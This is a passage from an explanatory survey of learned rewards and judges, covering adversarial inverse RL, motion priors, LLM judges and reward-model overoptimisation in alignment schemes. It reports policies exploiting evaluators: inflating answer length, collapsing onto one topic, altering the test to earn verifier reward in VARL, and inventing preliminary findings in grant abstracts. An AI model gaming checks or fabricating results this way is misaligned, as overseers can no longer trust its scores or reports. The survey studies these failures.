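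Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which can be pictured as a hall, a warm room and a cold room. In the hall, button 1 takes an agent to the warm room and button 2 to the cold room, and the agent returns to the hall from either room. The true reward is +1 for being in the warm room and −1 for being in the cold one. A reward of +1 for pressing button 1 and −1 for pressing button 2 leads to the same best behaviour. If the buttons' destinations are swapped, an agent trained on the true reward learns to press button 2, while an agent trained on the other reward still presses button 1 and ends up in the cold room.

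The two rewards differ by what researchers call shaping. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, the reward

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the same best policy as r. Here s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the button example, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, Φ is 1 for the warm room, −1 for the cold room and 0 for the hall. Recordings of an expert in one environment can't distinguish between r and its shaped versions, however many there are.

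Fu and colleagues therefore gave shaping its own part of the discriminator. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the learned term is

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The network h can absorb the shaping, and the developer keeps g, which receives only the state, as the reward. At the solution, g provably equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state (the reward the expert can expect from there on) plus another constant.

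The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the environment has no randomness, that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and that training reaches its optimum. It also requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly, because some state can lead to either of them in one step, or through a chain of such links. The button example fails this condition because the agent always alternates between the hall and a room, so we can't tell from its behaviour how much the hall is worth compared with the rooms. Letting the agent stay in place for a step would fix this.

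These assumptions are strong, but some restriction is unavoidable. Fu and colleagues also proved that a learned reward must depend on the state alone to produce the right behaviour under every possible change to the environment's dynamics. The leftover constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but when an agent can end an episode early, the constant can determine whether it tries to.

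### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with four actions and 16 states, only one of which gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended on the state alone. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead. They then changed where the actions led and found the best policy for each recovered reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the state-action reward was only slightly better than acting at random.

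In a larger test, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going around one side of a wall, and then the opening moved to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced a new policy that reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs, so that it had to move differently.

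| What carries over to the disabled ant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The policy trained by GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from the whole-trajectory method | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its two hind legs. Neither the other learned rewards nor GAIL's policy got it to move forwards. But the ant trained on AIRL's reward scored only about 41% as high as one trained on the true reward.

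Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's finished policy and didn't train a new policy on its discriminator's score, so the −58.8 doesn't measure how well a plain discriminator works as a reward. The whole-trajectory method had already done badly on the intact ant, so its failure here is only weak evidence about transfer. AIRL's own action-dependent reward is a more informative comparison. That version also has the policy's density in the discriminator, but it failed too, which suggests that removing the density isn't enough without restricting the reward to states.

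Preventing the reward from depending on actions can make ordinary imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with one that couldn't, with no change of environment. The expert scored 1,811.

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues report that learned rewards tend to fit the current policy and "forget" the signal they gave to earlier ones. A reward taken from the end of training is therefore hard to optimise from scratch. A new policy starts out acting almost at random, in situations the old policy had stopped visiting, and the discriminator may no longer score those situations sensibly. To reduce the problem, they kept training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, a form of replay buffer. The ideal f doesn't depend on the policy once training has succeeded, but a real network has to keep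 training on bad behaviour to keep scoring it low.

Finn and colleagues note that when the discriminator also trains on old samples, q should be the density of the whole mixture of policies. If q were only the newest policy's density, the recovered reward would partly reflect the older policies' behavior.

Later work treats transfer as only partly solved. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions again and tries to keep it transferable by also learning a particular kind of shaping term. *oIRL* (2020) states that rewards learned from demonstrations are generally "heavily entangled" with the environment's dynamics and credits adversarial methods with "some success" in reducing this. It extends AIRL by splitting the policy into several sub-policies, each active for many steps. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards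 from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) warns that simply separating expert text from policy text teaches style more than reasoning quality.

The ant and maze experiments were also favourable cases for recovering a reward, because the experts were policies trained in a simulator on a known reward. A true reward therefore existed, and the experts were close to optimal for it. Recorded human behaviour may not meet either condition.

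### Motion priors

Animators have a more modest use for a reusable discriminator. They want a simulated character to do a task, such as walking to a target and punching it, while moving like a person. They can easily write a reward for reaching the target, but not one for natural movement.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained a discriminator to supply the second reward. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors. The discriminator receives two consecutive moments of movement and learns to output 1 if they come from recordings of real motion and −1 if they come from the character. The character's reward for style is

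$$r = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

and the reward for the task is added with equal weight. The discriminator doesn't receive the goal of the task, so in principle one discriminator could serve many tasks.

With about seven minutes of recorded walking, jogging and running, a character walked at low target speeds and switched to jogging and then running as the target speed rose. Given clips of walking and clips of punching, it learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed both actions.

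The discriminator could correct only errors that were visible in its inputs. When Peng and colleagues removed joint speeds from those inputs, a character meant to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. In another case, a character meant to do a front flip just shuffled forwards to avoid falling. With large collections of clips, AMP also suffered from mode collapse, imitating only a few of the recorded movements.

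Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator from scratch for every policy. They thought reuse should be possible in principle, but each discriminator had trained on movements from a policy doing one task, which could make it less suitable for others. Another problem is that if the character's movements match the recordings perfectly, the discriminator's best output is 0 everywhere, and every natural movement earns the same reward of 0.75. A replay buffer and a gradient penalty made AMP's training more stable, and the buffer may also have helped the discriminator retain what it learned from the character's early failures, but neither makes the discriminator's score a fixed measure of natural movement.

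Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model trained only on recorded motion. SMP stands for score-matching motion priors, where "score" means the direction in which the data's density rises fastest. After training, they froze the model and used it as a reward:

1. Take a clip of ten frames from the simulated character and add a known amount of random noise.
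2. Ask the diffusion model to predict the noise.
3. Give a high reward if the prediction is close to the noise that was added, and a low reward if it isn't.

$$r = \exp\left(-w\,\|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\|^2\right)$$

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the prediction and w sets how quickly the reward falls. The model learned to remove noise from natural movements, so its predictions should be worse for unnatural ones. Its training doesn't involve a policy, so its reward for a given movement doesn't change as the character improves, apart from random noise and a running adjustment of scale.

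A frozen model still has to score clumsy early movements unlike anything in its training data. Mu and colleagues rely on noise to make its predictions more reliable on these movements, because with enough noise they look much like the heavily noised recordings the model trained on. But heavy noise also hides detail and can push a character towards generic, averaged movement. They therefore averaged the prediction error over three noise levels to balance reliability against detail.

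One such model learned 100 styles of movement from more than 20 hours of recordings. Developers can select a style by its label or blend two styles, such as walking with high knees and holding the arms out like an aeroplane. They can also discard the recordings, because the model generates the starting poses for training new policies. Training a diffusion model usually took less than five hours on one graphics card. Training a policy on one task then took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for AMP, which used a smaller discriminator for a single style.

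Mu and colleagues report that the movements are about as good as those from the best adversarial methods, so the gain is more in reuse than in quality. The reward can still be wrong. The image models scored simple pictures too highly, and a motion model might do the same with a simple movement that no person makes. If a policy found such a movement, the frozen model would keep rewarding it, whereas AMP's discriminator could learn to reject it.

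*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) keeps the reusable diffusion model of Mu and colleagues frozen and trains a small additional network to adapt the model's predictions to the context. That network learns from the recordings most relevant to the context, so this version needs the motion data again.

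## Judges trained alongside language models

When the policy is a language model, the evaluator can also be frozen or keep training, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared the two. The target distribution here is a set of reference answers from people or a stronger model. The evaluator, usually called a judge or critic, learns to distinguish these from the policy's answers.

A gradient can't pass through a language model's choice of words, so the model, called the policy, learns by reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each question, typically four to sixteen, and the judge scores them. The update then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Only differences between scores for the same question matter, so giving every answer 0.9 has the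 same effect as giving every answer 0.5.

### Frozen and refitted judges

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used a method called PARED to test both kinds of judge in otherwise matched runs. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 reference answers, half for adults and half for children. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, first trained on these answers by maximum likelihood (supervised fine-tuning).

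PARED has a separate discriminator for each audience. Each discriminator receives eight numbers describing an answer, rather than its text: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length in tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights besides a constant, and a developer can inspect them all.

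In one run the researchers fitted the discriminators to the initial policy and then froze them. In the other they kept refitting the discriminators, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to the policy's recent answers and the matching reference answers.

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, first 50 updates | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average answer length, last 50 updates | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
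| AUC on held-out questions near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Wins against the original model, before any fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |

AUC here is the probability that a random reference answer gets a higher score than a random answer from the policy. It is 1 if the discriminator scores every reference answer above every policy answer, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. An AUC of 0.076 means the frozen discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert than the reference answer in about 92 of 100 pairs, even though the policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the reference answers, which averaged 532 tokens.

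The weights explain how this happened. The adult discriminator divides an answer's token count by 2,048, then gives the result a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by roughly ten, ignoring interactions between length and the other features. When the researchers fitted the discriminator, longer answers were somewhat more likely to be reference answers. That stopped being true as the policy's answers grew longer, but the weights were already fixed.

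After fine-tuning, the discriminator could barely tell the policy's answers from the reference answers. The AUC at the start of the refitted run was 0.522, so the large weights on length reflected a small difference, which the policy then exaggerated. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning, the initial AUC was 0.831, and the policy's answers stayed close to the reference answers in length even with a frozen discriminator. A frozen discriminator may therefore be easier to exploit when the policy already resembles the target, though a comparison of only two starting points is weak evidence for this.

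Freezing the discriminator did little harm once the researchers removed length from the features. The fine-tuned policy then won 83.7% of comparisons when trained with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% when trained with a refitted one. So the damage came from length, which the policy could exploit. Length was easy to remove because PARED has eight named features, but a judge that reads whole answers may rely on many such cues that nobody can list in advance.

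The refitted discriminator's AUC of 0.54 doesn't show that the policy had matched the reference answers. A separate measure of the distance between the two sets of features tripled during the run, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. This kind of discriminator can do no better than chance once the average features, squares and products agree, and two distributions can agree on all 44 averages while differing in other ways. A finite image discriminator can likewise be unable to tell generated images from real ones even though the generator hasn't learned the target.

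Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also keep training the discriminator. Their method, GAD, teaches a student model to imitate a stronger teacher using only the teacher's text. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. According to *SODA* (2026), GAD has a warm-up stage before adversarial training begins. During the warm-up, the student trains to maximize the likelihood of the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

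For this kind of pairwise training, the ideal score is the logarithm of the density ratio between the teacher and whichever student supplied the rejected answers. Suppose the teacher gives a long answer half of the time and the student only 20% of the time. Long answers then score log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and short ones score −0.47. If the student shifts to 90% long answers, an updated discriminator gives long answers −0.59 and short ones 1.61, which pushes the student back toward short answers. A discriminator that still trains on the old student's answers keeps rewarding long ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this dependence on the student for GAD's reward. It proposes keeping some comparisons in the discriminator's training over time to steady the reward, while the student still learns from fresh answers.

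A frozen judge can also destroy variety. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) asked a policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. The reference set was 5,000 biomedical abstracts. In one run, the frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated, and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effect of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic by the study's definition.

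This mode collapse is what we would expect from Metz and colleagues' account of fixed discriminators. With a judge that trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then recovered. If most generated abstracts are about oysters and hardly any real ones are, the word "oyster" becomes a strong sign of a fake. But the frozen judge, Haiku, also differed from the other judge in that it had never trained on the reference abstracts and gave only a win or a loss instead of a probability. The PARED runs are therefore better evidence about the effect of freezing.

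### Learning style or learning correctness

Refitting keeps a judge up to date, but it doesn't determine which differences the judge learns. A judge might separate human from machine answers by length or punctuation, regardless of whether the answers are correct.

*Right in the Right Way* tested this on bug fixing. Its method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of a verifier that runs tests on the repaired code, so a wrong fix gets no reward and a correct one gets more if it resembles a human programmer's. When the researchers trained a policy on the discriminator's score alone, it learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy didn't improve. With both rewards, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. A policy trained only on the verifier's reward tended to rewrite the whole program.

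An ideal discriminator would have raised accuracy on its own. If every human fix works, a fix that fails must have come from the policy and should score 0. The real discriminator apparently never learned to recognise failing fixes, presumably because the text of a fix shows how large the edit is but not whether it works.

When the VARL discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, an even easier cue, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as the two models reacted to each other. The researchers stabilized training by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. As in PARED, they had to decide beforehand which properties the discriminator could compare.

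Fanconi and colleagues try to remove the shortcut by changing the labels used to train their critic, which scores written reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any policy reasoning that reaches the same final answer. The negative examples are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning to which they have added errors. Both styles now appear among the positive and the negative examples, so the critic has to rely on something other than style. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are rough, because faulty reasoning can reach the right answer. Their method also departs from adversarial imitation, because the critic no longer estimates the density ratio between expert and policy.

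Bou and colleagues designed the task to leave little room for differences in style. In their method, RAL (reinforced adversarial learning), the judge is a language model that receives a question and one final answer, without the reasoning. It replies with a single letter for "reference" or "generated", and the probability it gives to "reference" is the policy's only reward. They first tested RAL on three tasks where a program could check the results, but they didn't use the program in training: multiplying two four-digit numbers, combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a set value (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

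| Training | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, average reward | Molecular formulas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| Verifier's reward | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| Verifier's reward times judge's score | 92.5% | 0.854 | 77.6% |
| RAL, judge the size of the policy | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| RAL, best larger judge | 94.9% | 0.878 | 81.6% |

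With a large enough judge, RAL matched training on the verifier's reward in the first two tasks, where the small leads are within the margin of error, and clearly beat it in the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that the verifier's reward is too coarse for a policy that starts out weak. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing, whereas a judge may still score some wrong answers above others. Plain fine-tuning beat both methods on the molecular formulas, so that task gives little reason to prefer adversarial training. RAL also trained for longer than the verifier-based runs.

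### How a judge near chance can still be right

In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores still tended to be lower for answers with larger errors. These two results are compatible. Every reference answer is the correct product, so if a share p of the policy's answers is correct, an ideal discriminator should score a correct answer 1/(1 + p) and a wrong one 0. As the policy approaches the target, the score for a correct answer therefore falls towards 1/2, while any remaining wrong answers should still score 0.

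| Share of the policy's answers that are correct | Ideal score, correct answer | Ideal score, wrong answer | Accuracy of the ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0 | 52.5% |

In the last row, 95% of the policy's answers are identical to reference answers, so the ideal judge is barely better than chance at telling the two apart, though it still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

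The order of the scores also stays the same throughout training, whereas the scores of the dogs and owls rose and fell with the generator's proportions. The target gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so their density ratio is zero however often the policy produces them. When a question has one correct answer, this ordering fully determines the target distribution, so the judge's scores identify the target as long as the policy still makes enough mistakes to train the judge. When a question has many acceptable answers, the scores again depend on which of them the policy gives too often.

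An ideal judge would give every wrong answer a 0, however close it was. If the real judge scored closer answers higher, as the correlation with error suggests, that came from how the network generalises rather than from the objective. Some of the correlation may also reflect only the difference between correct answers, which have zero error, and wrong ones.

GRPO helps the policy learn from such a judge. RAL divides the differences within each group by their standard deviation, so four answers that score 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 produce the same update as four that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A judge near chance can therefore still produce full-sized updates, which help the policy if the judge ranks the answers roughly correctly but train it on noise if the ranking is mostly random.

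It is less clear that the judge inferred correctness from the reference answers alone. The judge's instructions for multiplication describe the references as exact products. For Countdown-Code, they list the rules for a valid solution and report whether the policy altered the test. The judge was a pretrained language model that presumably already knew some arithmetic, so training may have taught it to apply a standard it had been given. The instructions for molecular formulas contain no such hint beyond the question itself, which makes that task a fairer test.

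### Two results on the same puzzle

VARL and RAL reached opposite results on Countdown-Code. In VARL, a policy trained only on the discriminator's reward hardly improved at solving the puzzles. RAL's policy matched one trained on the verifier's reward. The two experiments used the same kind of puzzle but differed in almost everything else.

| | VARL, discriminator's reward only | RAL |
|---|---|---|
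| Policy | 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the references | 1.7 billion parameters, already able to reason step by step |
| Judge | Same size as the policy | 1.7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Reference answers | From o4-mini, 10% of them cheating | From GPT-5.5, all checked by a program |
| Judge's input | The complete solution and test files | The expression, the rules, and whether the test changed |
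| Training | One pass through 15,000 puzzles | About 17 passes before the 32-billion judge's policy overtook the verifier's |

Judge size clearly matters within RAL. Policies with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, the 14-billion judge came close to the verifier, and only the 32-billion judge, nearly 19 times the size of the policy, surpassed it. But size can't be the whole explanation for the difference from VARL. RAL's policy did far better than plain fine-tuning even with a judge of its own size, scoring 0.718 against 0.449. (These are average rewards, and a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2, so they correspond to roughly 65% and 31% of puzzles solved.)

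The length of training may matter as much. VARL trained for a single pass of about 117 updates, and its policy was frozen for the first 20 while the discriminator warmed up. RAL needed thousands of updates. Early in training, a judge can succeed using superficial cues, and it gains nothing by checking the arithmetic until the policy removes those cues. A short run might end before that happens. Training VARL's discriminator for longer, or giving it RAL's compact input, would show which difference matters more.

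VARL's main result on this puzzle is that a discriminator reduced cheating. The policy submits a solution and a copy of the test that checks it, so it can earn the verifier's reward by changing the test. With the verifier's reward alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even when the researchers penalised it for straying from the fine-tuned model. Multiplying that reward by the discriminator's score cut cheating to 1%, and the share of puzzles the policy really solved rose from 20% to 60%. With the discriminator, cheating began to spread around update 30 and then disappeared, probably because the discriminator had learned to treat it as a sign that the policy wrote the submission.

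A tenth of the discriminator's positive examples were cheats, so it wasn't detecting cheating as such. If we treat all cheats as alike, a cheat's ideal score is 0.10/(0.10 + h), where h is the share of the policy's answers that cheat. When 96% of the answers cheat, a cheat scores about 0.09 and an honest answer 0.96. When 1% cheat, a cheat scores 0.91 and an honest answer 0.48, so at that point an ideal discriminator would encourage cheating until it reached 10%, the same share as in the references.

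VARL's policy stayed well below that, which is better than the objective requires. One reason might be that when 1% of answers cheat, about 92% of groups of eight contain no cheating, so the policy can rarely learn that cheating would be rewarded. Whatever the reason, the discriminator penalizes anything the policy does more often than the references do, so it protects against cheating only to the extent that the references are free of it.

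The references also limit how well a judge can assess truth. In their most ambitious experiment, Bou and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals, given only a title. After training, human evaluators with biomedical training who saw a real abstract and a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time (chance is 50%). The rate was 44% for the same policy before training and 21–37% for leading commercial models. When the evaluators were five language models that had no part in the training, the average rate rose from at most 4% to about 35%.

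One successful abstract, on rejuvenating aged blood stem cells, reports that the applicants have identified a particular gene as critical and have preliminary data to support this. Both the applicants and the data are invented. Real abstracts report preliminary findings, so an abstract with invented findings is closer to the target distribution than one stating that there are none. The judge receives only a title and an abstract, so it cannot check whether the findings are real.

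### What the judge remembers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) measured how much a language-model critic depends on old answers. Its method, RARO, uses one model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's, reasoning in writing before it says which is the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a replay buffer of all the policy's past answers.

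On university-style mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer and 35.4% without it. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to fluctuate sharply after about 300 updates. Cai and colleagues found that the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one once the critic could no longer detect it, much as the image generators cycled through their ring of clusters. Eventually the critic called every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped learning.

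The option to declare a tie normally keeps the critic from guessing. In the mathematics runs, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose a side only when it is more than 55% sure. A policy that matches the expert then gets a steady reward instead of a random one. The trained critic declared ties about 70% of the time, and removing the option cut accuracy to 38.6%. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the critic had to judge single answers instead of comparing the policy's answer with an expert's. RAL also judges single answers, so a pairwise critic isn't always necessary, though RAL's larger judges may make up for the lack of a comparison.

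The grant experiment shows most directly what a judge retains. Each update of the judge used 1,024 new abstracts from the policy and 512 old ones from the previous 500 batches, with a real abstract for each. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy learned new ways to fool it, then recovered. Its accuracy on old abstracts stayed high throughout, so the judge could learn to detect the policy's new abstracts without losing its ability to detect earlier ones.

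This may overstate how general the judge's memory was. The judge had trained on most of those old abstracts when they were new, and a model of its size could recognise some of them, as BigGAN's discriminator recognised its training photographs. A better test would be to save an early version of the policy, have it write new abstracts, and give those to the final judge. Olsson and colleagues ran essentially this test on image discriminators in their tournaments.

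Developers also deliberately limit these judges' training. RAL skips most updates to the judge while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%, and VARL does the same at 80%. A judge that separates the two sets too easily may score all of the policy's answers near zero and give the policy little to learn from. So the final judge isn't the best one its data could have produced.

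### Using the judge after training

Cai and colleagues reused their critic to choose among the trained policy's answers. The policy wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and the critic compared them in a knockout tournament with four votes per match. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the winner was correct 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a single answer. The critic had trained only on pairs with one expert answer, so comparing two of the policy's answers was a slightly new task, but its training evidently transferred. Some of the gain may not need a trained critic, because picking the most common of 16 answers also often helps in mathematics.

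For poems, however, having the critic choose the best of the policy's attempts made no clear difference. With GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy's poems beat the human originals 25.0% of the time with or without this selection. The 3-billion-parameter policy's rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, an increase close to the margin of error. This fits the argument about multiplication. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, which the critic can keep recognising whatever the policy does. For poems, the critic may have learned mainly how the policy's work differed from human work at that point in training, which needn't help it choose between two of the policy's own poems.

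PARED shows a similar gap between separating sources and ranking answers. Its discriminators separated GPT-5.1's reference answers from those of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But the answer they ranked best out of 16 by GPT-OSS-20B beat a random one only 58% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the 16 answers being too alike. However, the pooled AUC also fell from 0.88 to 0.68 when both sets of answers came from GPT-5.1, one written with the instructions for the audience and one without. The discriminators were probably detecting largely which model had written each answer.

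None of the PARED, VARL, RAL or RARO experiments trained a fresh policy against the finished judge, and none clearly tested that judge on a model it hadn't trained against. RARO came closest, because Cai and colleagues also ran tournaments for the models they compared it with, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 50.8%. It is unclear from the paper whether RARO's critic judged those matches, but if it did, it had some success with another model's answers.

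The experiment would be simple to run. A developer would freeze the final judge, retrain the policy from its starting point, and compare the result with a run in which the judge keeps learning. Fu and colleagues found that rewards from the end of adversarial imitation were hard to optimise from scratch, because they no longer provided the signal that had guided the policy early in training. RARO's critic could have the same problem despite its buffer. Cai and colleagues warn that it may favour very different answers at different points in training, so the outcome could depend on which version the developer saved.

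## What this implies for evaluators in alignment schemes

Some alignment researchers hope that adversarial training could produce an evaluator worth keeping. Nobody can write down human values precisely enough to train an AI system on them directly, but an evaluator that keeps training against an increasingly capable agent might learn an accurate model of what people want.

One such scheme is the oversight league. The name comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which trained against a league of opponents that included its own earlier versions. In an oversight league, people supply a fixed set of examples of good behaviour. The agent trains to get high scores from the evaluator, while the evaluator trains to score those examples high and the agent's attempts low. As the agent improves, its attempts look more like good behaviour, so the evaluator trains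 on bad examples that are harder to detect.

The scheme assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any frozen evaluator, that people can't improve fast enough to do the judging themselves, and that even a brief period in which the agent can fool the evaluator could be disastrous. The evaluator therefore gets some training that the agent doesn't. It trains against simulations of the agent's next few updates, a variant of unrolling. A program also searches for inputs that get extremely high scores, and the evaluator learns to reject them. This search covers some of the inputs that resemble neither the good examples nor the agent's attempts. Ordinary discriminator training doesn't constrain the scores of such inputs.

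The case for the scheme has four steps:

1. The agent finds the evaluator's errors.
2. Training corrects those errors.
3. The corrections converge, so the evaluator eventually stops changing.
4. The final evaluator scores behaviour the way people would want it to.

### How optimization finds an evaluator's errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can exploit a frozen evaluator. The evaluators were reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the initial policy. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then learned from these labels. Gao and colleagues froze each proxy, optimized against it, and tracked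 how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the initial one, which is a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. The gold score followed

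$$R_{bon}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the first formula is for best-of-n sampling, the second is for reinforcement learning, and α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the true score rises, peaks and then falls. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n sampling then does best at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per answer. At d = 4, or about 24 million samples, the whole gain has disappeared. The formula is fairly trustworthy for best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

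Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly surprising if you expect more capable agents to exploit an evaluator sooner, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

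These results support the claim that an agent finds the evaluator's errors, but only where the evaluator overrates an answer, because optimization leads the agent towards such answers. If the evaluator underrates some kind of good answer, the agent learns to avoid it and so never produces the examples that might expose the mistake. In an oversight league, only the human examples can correct this kind of error, and their number is fixed.

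### Correcting the errors between rounds

A GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples, whereas the proxies of Gao and colleagues trained only on answers from the initial policy. Over-optimization of a frozen reward model is therefore weak evidence about co-trained evaluators. Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if developers periodically collect fresh human judgments and train a new reward model on them. They split the total distance d into k equal rounds and assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k rounds together give

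$$R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.39βd to the true score. Taken literally, the formula also implies that the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Iteration doesn't help with the losses that α captures. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, only half of any increase in the score is real improvement, because selecting high scores also selects for high noise. A new proxy with equally noisy scores has the same problem.

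Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means training a policy on a reward model of human preferences. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new answers from the latest policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

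After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large divergences with every method of combining labels across rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, and training on only the newest labels worked less well. This agrees with the evidence from replay buffers, though using all the labels also meant training on more data. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in all of them.

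The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in every round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better evaluator couldn't repair a policy that had already exploited a worse one, partly because the policy's answers had lost their variety. Averaging the old and new weights improved the mean result, but the runs that had over-optimized most still didn't recover.

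This confirms that refitting an evaluator corrects many of its errors, at least when each round brings fresh labels from a reliable source. It isn't a clean test of the formula, because the distances don't sum when the policy is restarted, and the runs that continued from the previous policy had already gone well past their peak.

An oversight league has no source of new judgments. Like a GAN, it labels behaviour by where it came from, so anything the agent does counts as bad. These labels can still correct errors that show up in a comparison with the human examples, such as the excess length in PARED. But if the agent does something good that isn't in those examples, the evaluator learns to score it low. The "fresh data" for the iterated reward models included new judgments as well as new outputs, while a GAN's discriminator gets only new outputs.

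The number of judgments may limit progress too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simple model in which every possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An evaluator learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the average gain over the initial policy is at most

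$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

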